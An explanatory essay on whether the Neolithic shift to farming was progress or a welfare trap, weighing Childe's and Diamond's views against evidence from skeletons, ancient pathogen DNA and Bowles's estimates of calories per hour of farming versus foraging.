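# The Neolithic agricultural transition: progress or welfare trap

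## What the Neolithic transition was and the two readings of it

The Neolithic transition was the shift from foraging to farming as people's main livelihood. For nearly all of the human past, everyone hunted, fished and gathered wild food. After the last ice age ended about 11,700 years ago, communities in several parts of the world independently came to live mainly on crops they sowed and animals they bred. According to *Advances in Genomics Approaches Shed Light on Crop Domestication*, people domesticated crops independently in the Near East, China, Mexico and Central America, the Andes, sub-Saharan Africa, eastern North America and the islands around New Guinea. Farming peoples then multiplied and spread, and some of their descendants came to live under kings, officials and tax collectors.

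Scholars disagree about whether the Neolithic transition was good for the people who lived through it. One tradition treats farming as the foundation of civilization. Another holds that it produced more food and more people but made most lives worse. Writers on both sides often conflate events thousands of years apart, so the terms and dates matter.

### Terms

Foragers, also called hunter-gatherers, live mainly by hunting, fishing and gathering. Gillis, Dal Corso and colleagues (2025) object in *Unravelling domestication* that dividing societies into foragers and farmers leaves out the many that tended wild plants or mixed several ways of getting food.

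Cultivation is the work of growing plants, such as sowing, weeding and watering. Domestication is genetic change over generations that makes a plant or animal depend on people. Wild wheat, for example, drops its seed when ripe, while domesticated wheat holds the grain until someone threshes it. Spengler, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Seeking consensus on the domestication concept*, point out that people can cultivate a plant without changing it, and argue that plants can also evolve domestication traits without being cultivated. They report that specialists have been moving away from the idea that clever inventors bred crops on purpose, and towards seeing domestication as a slow and mostly unconscious process.

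Sedentism means living in one place all or most of the year. Sedentism and farming can each occur without the other, as the archaeologist V. Gordon Childe warned readers in *Man Makes Himself* (1936). Fishing peoples on Canada's Pacific coast had villages of large, ornate wooden houses, while many cultivators in Asia, Africa and South America wore out their plots in a few seasons and moved on.

A state is a polity with officials, taxation and several levels of authority above the local community. Archaeologists can rarely observe officials or taxation directly, so they look for social classes, traces of administration and a ranking of settlements by size. The usual minimum is four levels of settlement, according to *Organizational complexity and demographic scale in primary states* (Sandeford, 2018). Around Susa, in what is now southwestern Iran, the four levels were 37 villages of about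 150 people, 13 larger villages, two small centres and Susa itself. The whole state had perhaps 13,000 to 26,000 people.

A welfare trap is a change that leaves most people worse off and that they cannot choose to reverse.

### Dates

The Near East has the best-studied record, which begins with settled people who did not farm. The Natufians lived in the Levant, the eastern edge of the Mediterranean, from about 15,000 to 11,650 years ago. Davin, Sindel and colleagues (2026), in *Modelling symbols among the first-sedentary communities*, describe them as the first foragers in the region to settle down, with stone buildings and graveyards. *A New Look at Shelter 131/51 in the Natufian Site of Eynan* estimates that 50 to 100 of them lived at Eynan, among half-sunken limestone structures beside a large spring in the upper Jordan valley.

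Later Natufians became more mobile again during the Younger Dryas, a cold and dry spell from roughly 12,900 to 11,500 years ago. Many archaeologists attribute this to the climate, though *Form and Function of Early Neolithic Bifacial Stone Tools* notes rival explanations. When warmth and rain returned, people founded bigger and more permanent villages. Davin and colleagues call the people of the first such villages, from about 11,650 to 10,600 years ago, hunter-cultivators. Fully agricultural communities followed from about 10,500 years ago.

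For a long time after that, there were farmers but no states. Between about 8,000 and 6,000 years ago, villagers on the plain of southern Iraq irrigated their fields on a small scale and lived in scattered settlements with no hierarchy among them, according to *Morphodynamic Foundations of Sumer*. Sandeford estimates that there were no more than 15 villages there in the first thousand years. The Susa state had formed by about 5,500 years ago, and a larger one grew up around the city of Uruk in the same era. The first states in the Near East therefore appeared some 5,000 years after its first full farming communities.

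In China the steps came closer together. Gillis and colleagues date the first domestication traits in two northern millets to about 6,500 years ago and in rice, further south, to about 6,000. People may have been sowing these plants before the traits appeared. Villages appeared at nearly the same time as these traits. By 5,000 years ago villages were dense across East Asia, and the chemistry of human bones confirms that villagers ate a lot of grain. The first state, at Erlitou on the central plains, dates from about 3,900 years ago.

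People in Mexico had domesticated maize from a wild grass before 9,000 years ago, but maize farming became common across the Americas only between about 4,500 and 3,500 years ago, according to *Multi-isotope analysis of mammal bones provides environmental context*. This was perhaps partly because early maize fed people poorly. Cobs from a rock shelter in Honduras suggest that some varieties were productive enough to be a staple by about 4,400 years ago, according to *Trans–Holocene Bayesian chronology for tree and field crop use*. Maize was therefore a minor crop for about half of its history as a domesticated plant. The state of Monte Albán, in Mexico's southern highlands, formed between 300 and 100 BC.

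| Region | Settled communities | Domesticated staple | Farming as main livelihood | First state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near East | 15,000 | by 10,500 | 10,500 | 5,500 |
| China | 6,500–6,000 | 6,500–6,000 | by 5,000 | 3,900 |
| Mexico | by 4,000 | before 9,000 | 4,500–3,500 | 2,300–2,100 |

*Approximate dates, in years before the present.*

The order differs from region to region. Near Eastern foragers settled thousands of years before they had domesticated crops, while Mexican foragers had a domesticated crop for thousands of years before they lived on it. People on the coast of Peru were building monumental centres such as Caral in the third millennium BC, before they had pottery. *Refining the Maritime Foundations of Andean Civilization* examines the hypothesis that much of their food came from the sea. The only regularity across the three regions in the table is that the state came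 late, after the other developments.

### Farming as progress

Childe gave the Neolithic Revolution its name. He wrote *Man Makes Himself* during the Depression, partly to show that history could still justify a belief in progress when the present did not. He thought the question "Have we progressed?" had no scientific answer, because the reply depends on the tastes, income and health of whoever is asked. He therefore measured progress by population, which can be counted, rather than by happiness. He used "revolution" to mean a change in how people get their living that makes the population grow faster, as the Industrial Revolution did in England.

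Farming passes that test easily. Foragers can eat only what their territory provides, and if they hunt too much they destroy the game. Farmers who want more food can sow more seed, and their children soon help with the work, since even toddlers can weed and scare off birds. Childe added that excavators in Europe had found several hundred times as many skeletons from the New Stone Age, when people farmed, as from the Old, although the New lasted less than a hundredth as long. This measure is crude, because older bones have had longer to decay, but nobody disputes that the population grew. In his later book *What Happened in History*, he called farming the escape from "the impasse of savagery", using "savagery" as a technical term for life on wild food. He thought humans would have remained a rare animal without farming.

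Childe's *The Urban Revolution* (1950) covers the second half of the story. In a Neolithic village of 200 to 400 people, nearly everyone had to produce food because the surplus was too small to support anyone who didn't. About 5,000 years ago, irrigation farming along the Nile, the Tigris and Euphrates, and the Indus began to yield enough to support resident specialists. Boats, carts and pack animals could bring the grain to a few centres. Peasants gave it as tithe or tax to a god or a divine king, and the temple or royal granary then fed smiths, merchants, priests and clerks. Sumerian cities in southern Iraq grew to between 7,000 and 20,000 people. The priests who ran the temple estates needed records that their colleagues and successors could read, so they invented writing and numerals. Clerks built on these to develop arithmetic, geometry, astronomy and the calendar.

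Parts of this account are out of date. *Man Makes Himself* leaves the impression that farming began once, in the Near East, but archaeologists now recognise many separate beginnings. Still, Childe was franker about the harms than his reputation suggests. He wrote that the peasant masses gained little, and that in Egypt metal did not replace their stone and wood tools. A tiny ruling class took most of the surplus and left the great majority with bare subsistence. His idea of progress is an increase in population and in what the most organised people could do. Evidence that ordinary villagers were hungry and ill does not refute it, because he was not measuring their welfare.

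### Farming as a trap

Jared Diamond, then at the medical school of the University of California, Los Angeles, condemned the adoption of farming in a short magazine essay, *The Worst Mistake in the History of the Human Race* (1987). He disputed the assumption that foragers took up farming because it gave them more food for less work. He said that living foragers such as the Bushmen of the Kalahari have plenty of leisure and a varied diet. He also drew on skeletons from Greece, Turkey and Illinois to argue that health fell when farming arrived.

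Diamond gave three reasons for the decline. Farmers got most of their food from one or a few starchy crops, which provided easily obtained calories but poor nutrition. They risked famine when one of these crops failed. They also lived in crowded settlements that traded with each other, which let parasites and infections spread. Epidemics could not take hold among small bands that kept shifting camp. In his account, tuberculosis and diarrhoeal disease appeared only after farming began, and measles and bubonic plague only after large cities developed.

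He also blamed farming for the rise of elites and for harm to women. Foragers store little food for a king to seize, he argued, so only a farming population could support an elite that produced none. Forager mothers had to carry their toddlers when they moved, so they spaced births about four years apart. A farming woman could bear a child every two years, which harmed her health. He described hiring villagers in New Guinea to carry his supplies. He gave a 110-pound bag of rice to a team of four men, and later found one small woman bent under it.

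The evidence for these charges is uneven. The New Guinea story is a single anecdote from the twentieth century. The evidence on class comes from royal tombs at Mycenae of about 1500 BC and Chilean mummies of about AD 1000. The Mycenaean tombs are thousands of years later than the first farmers in Greece, so they are better evidence about kingship than about early farming. Childe also mentions hereditary chiefs among American foragers, some of them with considerable wealth, so rank did not depend on farming. The claims about diet and infection are more directly relevant because they concern the farming village itself.

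Diamond's most important argument is about why people put up with farming. He proposed that as forager numbers rose at the end of the ice age, bands had to either limit their growth or find more food, and some began to farm. They could not foresee the results, and they enjoyed a brief abundance until population caught up with the harvest. Foragers rarely exceed one person per ten square miles, and Diamond put farmers at about a hundred times that density. He argued that the farming bands drove off or killed the bands that kept foraging, because "a hundred malnourished farmers can still outfight one healthy hunter."

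If that is right, the argument describes a trap rather than a mistake. A choice is a mistake only if someone would have done better by choosing differently, and in Diamond's account the band that saw the danger and refused to farm lost its land. If domestication was also as slow and unconscious as Spengler and colleagues believe, most people never faced a decision.

Spengler and colleagues are hostile to the whole tradition. They trace it to a 1966 conference called *Man the Hunter* and to the anthropologist Marshall Sahlins, who described foragers as the original affluent society and, they argue, exaggerated his data. The idea that farming was a Faustian bargain was popular among archaeologists in the 1980s and 1990s, and Spengler and colleagues consider it a Romantic revival of Eden. They may be right, which is a good reason to check the evidence, but the origin of the idea doesn't tell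 us whether early farmers had worse teeth.

Most people who know the trap reading today met it through the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who calls the agricultural revolution "history's biggest fraud" in his bestseller *Sapiens* and proposes that wheat domesticated humans. In an NPR interview carried by Michigan Public, *We Went From Hunter-Gatherers To Space Explorers, But Are We Happier?* (2015), Harari said that farming made humankind far more powerful but that the individual probably had a worse life afterwards. He credited the "fraud" line to Diamond, whose essay makes much the same point but uses the phrase "worst mistake".

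### What evidence can decide

Childe and Diamond agree that farming raised the population, that a small class took much of the surplus and that the peasants got little. The remaining dispute comes down to four questions that bones, seeds, genes and excavated houses can help answer.

Finding out whether individuals fared worse requires comparing the health, food and work of people before and after the change, preferably in the same place. It would be just as misleading to compare a thriving village with a starving forager band as to compare a band in good country with a village in a famine.

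If farmers did fare worse, why did farming spread? Diamond's answer is that farmers outbred and displaced everybody else. But people might also have taken up farming because wild food was running short and farming was the better option at the time, even if their great-grandchildren ended up worse off than earlier foragers had been. The ancestry of later populations should help distinguish these explanations, because it should change if farmers displaced local foragers but not if those foragers took up farming themselves.

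The transition was a trap, rather than just a bad bargain, only if people could not go back to their earlier way of life. The dates already cast some doubt on the trap reading. Natufians settled and then became mobile again, and foragers in the Americas kept maize as a sideline for more than 4,000 years. For long stretches, at least, people could grow some food without committing to live on it. If the change did become irreversible, that happened well after the first sowing, and proponents of the trap reading have to explain when and how.

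Diamond lists despotism among the products of agriculture, yet farmers in the Near East lived for some 5,000 years without a state. Farming may have been necessary for states to form, but it was not enough to produce them quickly. The political scientist James Scott argues that the first states depended on grain they could tax and on people they could hold by force. To the extent that he is right, states caused some of the misery that Diamond attributed to farming.

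## What skeletons show about the health of the first farmers

Writing appeared thousands of years after farming, so researchers judge the first farmers' health mainly from their skeletons. Diamond's best numbers come from Dickson Mounds, a burial site in the Illinois River valley where archaeologists excavated about 800 skeletons. People there turned to intensive maize farming around AD 1150. Diamond reported that the maize farmers had nearly 50 percent more enamel defects than the foragers before them and four times as much anaemia. He also reported that life expectancy at birth fell from about 26 years to 19.

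In *Paleopathology at the Origins of Agriculture* (1984), edited by the anthropologists Mark Cohen and George Armelagos, contributors compared the skeletons of foragers and farmers region by region and mostly found that health had declined. The book concluded that populations grew while living conditions got worse. Wells and Stock (2020), in *Life History Transitions at the Origins of Agriculture*, describe this as the dominant view ever since.

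Armelagos had also worked on Dickson Mounds, and the site is one of the cases in the volume, so Diamond's example isn't independent support for the general claim. The example is also very late. People in eastern North America had domesticated local plants thousands of years earlier, so Dickson Mounds is evidence about the switch to relying heavily on maize, not about the beginning of farming.

### How the measures work

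Adult height is the simplest measure of health. Researchers use an equation to estimate it from the length of a thigh bone. A child who is short of food or fighting an infection diverts energy from growth. Macintosh, Pinhasi and Stock (2016), in *Early Life Conditions and Physiological Stress following the Transition to Farming*, explain that children can catch up if the trouble is mild or brief, but that doing so strains the body and is often incomplete. A short adult may therefore have been hungry or sick as a child.

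The first farmers may also simply have inherited their short stature. Inherited differences account for about 80 percent of the variation in height within many modern populations, according to Marciniak, Bergey and colleagues (2022), in *An integrative skeletal and paleogenomic analysis of stature variation*. If farmers migrate into a region and replace the foragers, average height can change without any child eating worse than before.

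Enamel defects are grooves or pits in the teeth. The enamel of permanent teeth forms in layers during childhood, and a severe illness or food shortage can interrupt this. Enamel doesn't repair itself, so the defects remain decades after the person recovers. Researchers can't identify the cause from the defect alone, and Marciniak and colleagues list disease, metabolic deficiencies, malnutrition and weaning as possibilities. A community that began weaning children at a different age might therefore have more or fewer defects even if food was as plentiful as before.

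Porous lesions are patches of tiny holes, usually a millimetre across or less, in the roof of the eye socket or the vault of the skull. In the mid-twentieth century researchers attributed lesions in both places to severe anaemia in infancy. When the body is short of red blood cells, the marrow that makes them can expand and thin the bone around it. *Childhood skeletal lesions common in prehistory are present in living forager-farmers* (Anderson, Blackwell and colleagues, 2025) reports that specialists now also blame infections, injuries and various dietary deficiencies, although anaemia is still the first diagnosis they consider. Lesions with no sign of healing occur almost only in people who died before the age of 15, so a partly healed lesion in an adult formed in childhood. The reported fourfold rise in anaemia at Dickson Mounds was a rise in porous lesions, which anaemia may or may not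 have caused.

Life expectancy is the least reliable of the four measures. Researchers estimate each person's age at death from the bones and then average the ages. The estimates are imprecise for people over 40, and the average age at death in a cemetery equals life expectancy at birth only if the population was neither growing nor shrinking.

Suppose that half of all children die at 2 and the other half live to 50. Life expectancy at birth is 26, and if the same number of babies are born every year, the average age in the cemetery is also 26. If births instead rise by 1 percent a year while everyone's chances of survival stay the same, the average age in the cemetery drops to about 20, because the people dying at 50 were born when there were about 40 percent fewer births and so make up a smaller share of the dead. In general, if a population grows at a yearly rate *r*, the number of deaths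 at age *x* is smaller by a factor of (1 + *r*)^*x* than it would be if births had always been at their current level.

So population growth alone could produce most of the decline that Diamond reported. Growth of 1 percent a year, which doubles a population in 70 years, is fast for prehistory, and people may well have died younger too. But early farming populations did grow. *Paleopathology Meets Public Health* (Bahmad, Ghssein and colleagues, 2026) cites an abrupt rise in the share of young skeletons in cemeteries as evidence that farming women had about two more births each. If those skeletons reflect more births, they can't all be evidence of shorter lives as well.

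### Height before and after farming

Most of the large studies since the 1980s have used height to measure health. Diamond wrote that the average height of men in Greece and Turkey had fallen six inches by 3000 BC. Marciniak and colleagues cite earlier estimates that the first farmers in western Europe and the eastern Mediterranean were about 10 cm shorter than the foragers before them.

Macintosh and colleagues examined 407 adult skeletons from Central and Southeast Europe, dating from about 7100 BC to AD 850. Forager men averaged 171.2 cm, while Neolithic farming men averaged 163.4 cm and were about 8 kg lighter. Forager women averaged 157.5 cm and farming women 152.0 cm. Women regained the foragers' height only in the early Middle Ages, some 6,000 years after the transition, when men were still almost 5 cm shorter than forager men had been.

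These are big differences, but the choice of samples favours the foragers. Few forager skeletons survive from Central Europe, so Macintosh and colleagues used two cemeteries in the Iron Gates, a stretch of the Danube in Serbia. The people there lived in fairly permanent settlements beside a rich and predictable supply of fish, and they seem to have been taller than foragers in western Europe. Most of the farmers' skeletons came from cemeteries in Germany, the Czech Republic, Slovakia and Hungary. These farmers probably did not descend from the Iron Gates people, as Wells, Pomeroy and Stock (2021), in *Evolution of Lactase Persistence*, note growing evidence that Europe's early farmers came from the Near East and did not descend from European foragers.

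Other researchers had also found signs of heavy childhood stress and infection in skeletons and teeth from several of the same farming cemeteries, particularly among women. The women also ate less animal protein than the men and had worse tooth decay. There is a hint of poorer health among foragers in contact with farmers, too. Women buried at Lepenski Vir, where such contact was common, were shorter than women at Vlasac, 3 km away, although Macintosh and colleagues warn that samples from single cemeteries are small.

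Marciniak and colleagues tried to separate the effects of genes on height from those of childhood conditions. They studied 167 prehistoric Europeans who had both DNA data and a height estimated from their bones. For each person they calculated a polygenic score, which adds up the small effects of many genetic variants associated with height in modern Europeans. They then used the whole sample to predict each person's height from the score, and compared the prediction with the height estimated from the bones. Neolithic people were on average 1.9 cm shorter than predicted, while the foragers before them were 2.0 cm taller, a gap of about 3.8 cm. Height relative to the prediction rose progressively after the Neolithic, through the Copper, Bronze and Iron Ages.

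This is the right kind of comparison, but the result is fragile. Only 23 of the 167 people lived before the Neolithic, and the scores explained only about 8 percent of the variation in height. When Marciniak and colleagues also corrected for general genetic ancestry, the gap between foragers and Neolithic people shrank to 2.8 cm. A gap at least that large would appear by chance about 12 times in 100 if there were no real difference. The gap between Neolithic people and later ones shrank to 0.4 cm. This correction may be too strong, because migrants brought both farming and a new ancestry to much of Europe, so correcting for ancestry can also remove some of the effect of farming.

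The largest study of this type gives less support to the claim of decline. In *Effects of ancestry, agriculture, and lactase persistence on the stature*, Micó Pérez, Oliart Caravatti and colleagues (2025) analysed the thigh bones and genomes of 659 people from across western Eurasia. They found that Neolithic people were only modestly shorter than the foragers before them and that genes explained at least part of the difference. Their study is a better guide to western Eurasia as a whole than that of Marciniak and colleagues because it includes almost four times as many people, though it doesn't rule out severe stunting in particular places.

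Outside Europe, the pattern varies even more. In *Long-term trends in human body size track regional variation in subsistence transitions*, Stock, Pomeroy and colleagues (2023) assembled data on 3,507 skeletons from 366 sites in seven regions. They plotted height against date rather than sorting people into foragers and farmers, because so many communities both foraged and farmed.

| Region | How farming began | What happened to adult height |
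|---|---|---|
| Levant | Gradually, with local species | Men's fell from 20,000 to 9,000 years ago, then held steady; women's was fairly steady throughout |
| China | Gradually, with local species | Steady, except that women's fell after 3,000 years ago |
| Southern Europe | Fairly quickly, with Near Eastern species | Fell from 10,000 to 6,000 years ago, then held steady |
| Central Europe | Mainly through migrants | Rose from 8,000 to 5,000 years ago |
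| Northern Europe | Late, with much herding | Rose from 7,000 years ago |
| Nile Valley | As a package from the Levant | No clear long-term trend |
| South Asia | With crops from several regions | Fell throughout the past 10,000 years |

*Regional trends reported by Stock and colleagues.*

The Levant is the most important case because farming began there first. Men there were getting shorter for thousands of years before anyone farmed. Once farming was well established, their height stayed about the same for 6,000 years. This pattern is hard to reconcile with the idea that farming made people short, although farming may have kept them from regaining their earlier height. In the pooled sample, too, much of the decline came before farming. *Multiproxy bioarchaeological data reveals interplay between growth, diet and population dynamics*, which uses 361 height estimates from the central Mediterranean,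 also describes the changes among the first farmers as part of trends that lasted for millennia before and after the transition.

In Central Europe, Macintosh and colleagues found a sharp fall in height and Stock and colleagues found a rise, largely because the studies have different starting points. Macintosh and colleagues compared the farmers with tall foragers from another region. The rise that Stock and colleagues describe begins shortly before the first farmers reached Central Europe, so it mostly covers the time after farming arrived. Both findings are consistent with early farmers being short and their descendants slowly growing taller.

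Stock and colleagues suggest that people in the Levant and China did comparatively well because they spent millennia combining wild food with crops suited to the local environment. They suggest that milk helped people in Northern and Central Europe. Most people lose the ability to digest lactose, the sugar in milk, after early childhood, but a genetic variant that preserves it became common in these regions. Micó Pérez and colleagues found that ancient people with the variant were a fifth of a standard deviation taller, or a little over a centimetre. That supports the milk hypothesis, but the effect is small, and migrants from the Eurasian steppe may also have made northern Europeans taller.

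Together, these studies make it very unlikely that height declined everywhere. Early farming probably stunted some populations, but others remained about as tall as before or became taller.

### The osteological paradox

In *The Osteological Paradox* (1992), James Wood and three colleagues challenged archaeologists' usual assumption that a group with more damaged skeletons was sicker. Bones and teeth take time to react to illness, so someone who dies within a few days of falling ill leaves a skeleton with no trace of it. A lesion shows that the person lived long enough to form one.

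Lesions can be more common on the skeletons of a healthier population, because a disease that kills quickly leaves no marks on bone. Suppose a disease infects 100 children in a hungry village and 100 in a well-fed one. In the hungry village, 60 die within a week and the 40 survivors develop lesions. In the well-fed village, only 20 die and the 80 survivors develop lesions. An archaeologist who later digs up all 200 people will find lesions on 40 percent of the skeletons from the hungry village and 80 percent of those from the well-fed one.

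A cemetery is also not a random sample of the people who once lived. The skeletons of six-year-olds come only from children who died at six, who were probably frailer than those who lived to seven. Lesions may therefore be much more common in a cemetery than they were among the living.

Early farmers might have more skeletal lesions than foragers because more of their children survived illnesses that would have killed forager children. Wood and colleagues argued that a rise in lesions is compatible with both better and worse health, but they did not show that more farmers' children survived in this way.

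Defenders of the usual interpretation had good replies. Alan Goodman, who had worked on the Dickson Mounds skeletons, answered in 1993 that researchers shouldn't rely on one kind of lesion, and generally didn't. They looked for several signs that agreed with each other and with what they knew about diet and living conditions. He and Armelagos had also found that adults at Dickson Mounds who had enamel defects died younger than those who didn't. If defects were a sign of toughness, those adults should have lived longer. Anderson and colleagues note a similar pattern in porous lesions, especially those of the eye socket, which are more common in the skeletons of children than in those of adults, and in young adults than in old ones.

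This shows that individuals with lesions tend to be worse off than others in their group, but it doesn't fully answer Wood and colleagues, because comparing people within a group can't settle which of two groups was healthier. In the example above, the scarred survivors might well die earlier than neighbours who never caught the disease, but the well-fed village would still be the healthier of the two.

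The paradox applies to height as well, because short, sickly children may be more likely to die before they grow up. But we can estimate the largest error this could cause. In an extreme case, foragers would lose the half of their children who would have been shortest as adults, and farmers would lose none. The average of the taller half of a normal distribution is 0.8 standard deviations above the overall average, and the standard deviation of height in the sample of Marciniak and colleagues is about 6.5 cm for each sex. The surviving foragers would therefore be about 5 cm taller than the farmers even if all the children had grown equally well. Real deaths would depend less closely on height, so the effect would be smaller. The paradox therefore can't explain the whole difference of nearly 8 cm among the men that Macintosh and colleagues studied, though it could explain part of the 3 or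 4 cm that Marciniak and colleagues found.

Wells and Stock accept that survival can improve while signs of illness become more common, but they don't conclude that farming was healthy. A body has limited energy to divide between growth, maintenance, reproduction and defence against infection. In their model, farming supplied more energy but settled life brought more infection, so farmers' bodies put more energy into immune defence and childbearing, and less into growth and maintenance. People might then survive infections that would otherwise have killed them, but in poorer condition. If this is right, whether farmers were healthier depends on whether one cares more about staying alive or about being well.

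### Porous lesions in living people

A dead person's medical history is usually unknown, so it helps to look for the same lesions in people with medical records. One such group is the Tsimane, an Indigenous people of about 17,000 in the Bolivian Amazon. They get 62 percent of their calories from starchy crops they grow, and also fish and hunt. Infections and parasites are common, and nearly a quarter of them die in childhood. Anderson and colleagues compared head CT scans of 375 Tsimane adults, almost all aged 40 or over, with up to two decades of medical records.

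The scans showed porous lesions of the skull vault in 12.3 percent of the adults and of the eye socket in 6 percent. These are minimum figures, since the scans can't show the finest holes. Although doctors rarely report such lesions in living people, the rates were within the range that archaeologists find in ancient cemeteries.

The eye-socket lesions were associated with weaker immune systems. People who had them had 31 percent fewer B cells, which make antibodies, and about half as many of the T cells that help the body respond to infections it has not encountered before. They may also have been more likely to get tuberculosis, but with so few cases, the data are compatible with anything from a lower risk to a risk nearly eight times as high. They did not have more of the other respiratory infections. The immune results are also uncertain, because only seven people with the lesions had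 the detailed blood tests.

Anderson and colleagues found that lesions of the skull vault did not predict any of the health problems they examined. Neither kind of lesion predicted anaemia in adults. One person had the kind of thickened skull that textbooks treat as proof of severe childhood anaemia, but had normal blood as an adult.

This complicates the usual reading of Dickson Mounds. Childhood anaemia may still cause the lesions, since it need not last into middle age. But most anaemic Tsimane children are not short of iron, and Anderson and colleagues think that inflammation from infection is a likelier cause of the anaemia in many cases. So even if the Illinois farmers were anaemic, as Diamond believed, their maize diet was not necessarily the cause. Older studies also tended to count lesions of the vault and the eye socket as one condition, which makes their results hard to interpret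 if only the eye-socket lesions are a sign of lasting poor health.

The results are evidence against the simplest version of the osteological paradox, which treats lesions as a sign of hardiness. Tsimane adults with eye-socket lesions had survived to at least 40 but still seemed worse off than their neighbours. The lesions were also less common at older ages, perhaps because people who had them died sooner, although some lesions may have healed. The study probably understates the harm because it leaves out everyone who died before 40.

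But it is a comparison within one population, so it has the same limitation as the evidence from Dickson Mounds. A direct test of the paradox would compare how common the lesions are in several living populations with different rates of child mortality. Stieglitz, who has worked with the Tsimane since 2004, points out in *Contemporary small-scale subsistence populations offer unique insights into human musculoskeletal health* (2024) that they are neither pure foragers nor pure farmers, and that their diet, diseases and birth rate differ from those of ancestral populations. Studying them can therefore help establish what a lesion means, but not how many lesions to expect in a Neolithic village.

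### Infections from animals

Skeletons are a poor guide to infectious disease because most infections leave no mark on bone. Even tuberculosis marks bone in only 3 to 5 percent of cases, according to Bahmad and colleagues. Researchers can now look for the DNA of the microbes. Sikora, Canteri and colleagues (2025), in *The spatiotemporal distribution of human pathogens in ancient Eurasia*, searched DNA from the teeth and bones of 1,313 people who lived in Europe and Asia over the past 37,000 years. Such samples contain DNA from the person, from soil microbes and sometimes from an infection in the blood at the time of death. Old DNA has characteristic chemical damage, which helped the researchers exclude modern contamination.

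Sikora and colleagues found most types of infection throughout the period, including among foragers, one of whom may have had diphtheria more than 11,000 years ago. But infections that people catch from animals did not appear until about 6,500 years ago, and they peaked about 5,000 years ago. Sikora and colleagues link their appearance to the spread of livestock and interpret it as direct evidence that keeping animals increased the burden of disease. However, one of the earliest cases is from a forager site in Denmark. People usually catch the gut bacterium found there from undercooked meat, so hunters could have caught it from game.

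The first of these infections appear surprisingly late, about 4,000 years after Near Eastern communities began living mainly by farming and at least a thousand years after farming reached southern Europe, between 8,000 and 7,500 years ago. The early farmers in the study by Macintosh and colleagues mostly lived between 7,300 and 6,900 years ago, so they were already short before the earliest DNA evidence of infections from animals. Macintosh and colleagues attribute their short stature to a monotonous diet rich in carbohydrates, childhood stress and hard physical work from a young age, none of which requires a new disease.

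The infections may be older than the earliest DNA. Sikora and colleagues could not reliably detect tuberculosis or brucellosis, which people catch from livestock. Bahmad and colleagues describe an 8,000-year-old sheep infected with brucellosis, so the disease was circulating in Neolithic herds at least 1,500 years before infections from animals appear in the human samples. DNA also survives best in cold, dry places, which makes it hard to date infections that began in the Near East. Testing animal bones should eventually help, but *Probing the zooarchaeological record across time and space for ancient pathogen DNA*, which found traces of 29 microbes in 346 animal remains, covers only the past 6,000 years.

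People in crowded villages could also catch diseases from each other rather than from animals. Bahmad and colleagues report that skeletons from Çatalhöyük, a large farming settlement in Turkey occupied from about 7100 to 5950 BC, show signs of greater exposure to disease. That was well before the animal infections that Sikora and colleagues detected. Diamond's argument about crowding may therefore apply to some of the larger early settlements, even if his argument about livestock mostly applies later.

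He was wrong that plague required large cities. Sikora and colleagues found plague bacteria in people who lived between about 5,700 and 5,300 years ago, at sites from western Russia to Lake Baikal in Siberia, where there were no cities. At several later sites, more than one person in the same burial place was infected, which suggests local outbreaks. These early strains lacked a gene that later helped plague spread through fleas, so they probably did not cause the bubonic plague of the Middle Ages. But they show that dangerous infections could spread over long distances among scattered communities.

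Sikora and colleagues link the further spread of animal infections to the migrations of herders from the Eurasian steppe, which began around 5,000 years ago. If the dates are roughly right, a large part of the disease burden came from large-scale herding and long-distance migration rather than from the first farms. The first farmers could not have taken this disease into account when they began farming, because it mainly affected people who lived thousands of years later.

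## Work, leisure and hunger among foragers and farmers

In *History lesson from the first farmers* (2011), the economist Samuel Bowles points out that the first farmers may have been sickly because they lived close to each other and to their animals. Their poor health therefore does not prove that farming was an inefficient way to get food. If farming had fed them for half the work, they would have gained some leisure even though their health got worse.

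Farming produced more food per hectare. In southwestern Colorado between AD 600 and 1300, maize yields averaged about 254 kg per hectare, judging from past rainfall. Subtracting storage losses, seed and inedible parts leaves roughly 630,000 kilocalories per hectare, so 1.2 hectares of maize could feed an adult who ate 2,000 kilocalories a day. A forager needed about 2,600 hectares, by Diamond's figure of one person per ten square miles. This comparison overstates farming's advantage because farmers also needed fallow land and woodland, but no plausible correction would close the gap.

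Food per hectare determines how many people can live in a place. It can rise while food per hour of work falls, so that people have to work harder to feed themselves.

### Calories per hour

In *Cultivation of cereals by the first farmers was not more productive than foraging* (2011), Bowles estimated how many calories people got per hour of farming and per hour of foraging. Nobody recorded the working hours of the first farmers, so he mostly used data on twentieth-century people who farmed with hand tools and had plenty of land.

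Bowles's figures for maize growers in Tepoztlán, Mexico, in 1944 illustrate his calculation. An hour in the fields produced 1.58 kg of maize. Bowles assumed that 10 percent of a harvest spoiled in storage and that farmers kept 5 percent of the rest for seed, which leaves 1.35 kg. Grinding that much maize with stone tools takes about 2.3 hours. About 79 percent of the grain ends up as food, at 3,650 kilocalories per kilogram. The household therefore gets about 3,900 kilocalories for 3.3 hours of work, or nearly 1,170 an hour. Bowles raised all his farming estimates by 7.9 percent because the first farmers probably had more land than recent ones, which brings the Tepoztlán estimate to 1,260 kilocalories an hour.

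That was the highest of his 15 estimates for cultivated cereals. The lowest was 764 kilocalories per hour, for rice in a Gambian village. The average was 1,041, compared with 1,662 for his five estimates of foraging, so farming yielded 63 percent as much.

Bowles then adjusted for risk and delay. A bad year hurts people more than an equally good year helps them, so an unreliable food supply is worth less than a steady one with the same average. To measure this, he used data on 206 farming women in Kenya, which show that women with more land had more children who survived to age five. A woman with 17 acres could expect 7.08 surviving children. With an even chance of the equivalent of 29 acres or 5, she could expect 6.80, the same as with a guaranteed 12 acres. The real variation in harvests was smaller than in this example. Bowles assumed that farmers relied on two crops and foragers on nine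 wild species, and estimated that risk reduced the value of farmers' food by 8 percent and of foragers' by 2 percent.

Delay matters because farmers work months before they eat. Since people are impatient, Bowles counted an hour of field work done a year in advance as 1.2 hours when he modelled a person deciding whether to plant. He counted it as only 1.02 hours when he modelled which groups would leave more descendants.

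| Comparison | Cultivated cereals | Wild foods | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment for risk or delay | 1,041 | 1,662 | 0.63 |
| A forager deciding whether to plant a little | 954 | 1,628 | 0.59 |
| Farming groups against foraging groups over generations | 951 | 1,628 | 0.58 |

*Average kilocalories per hour of work, as estimated by Bowles.*

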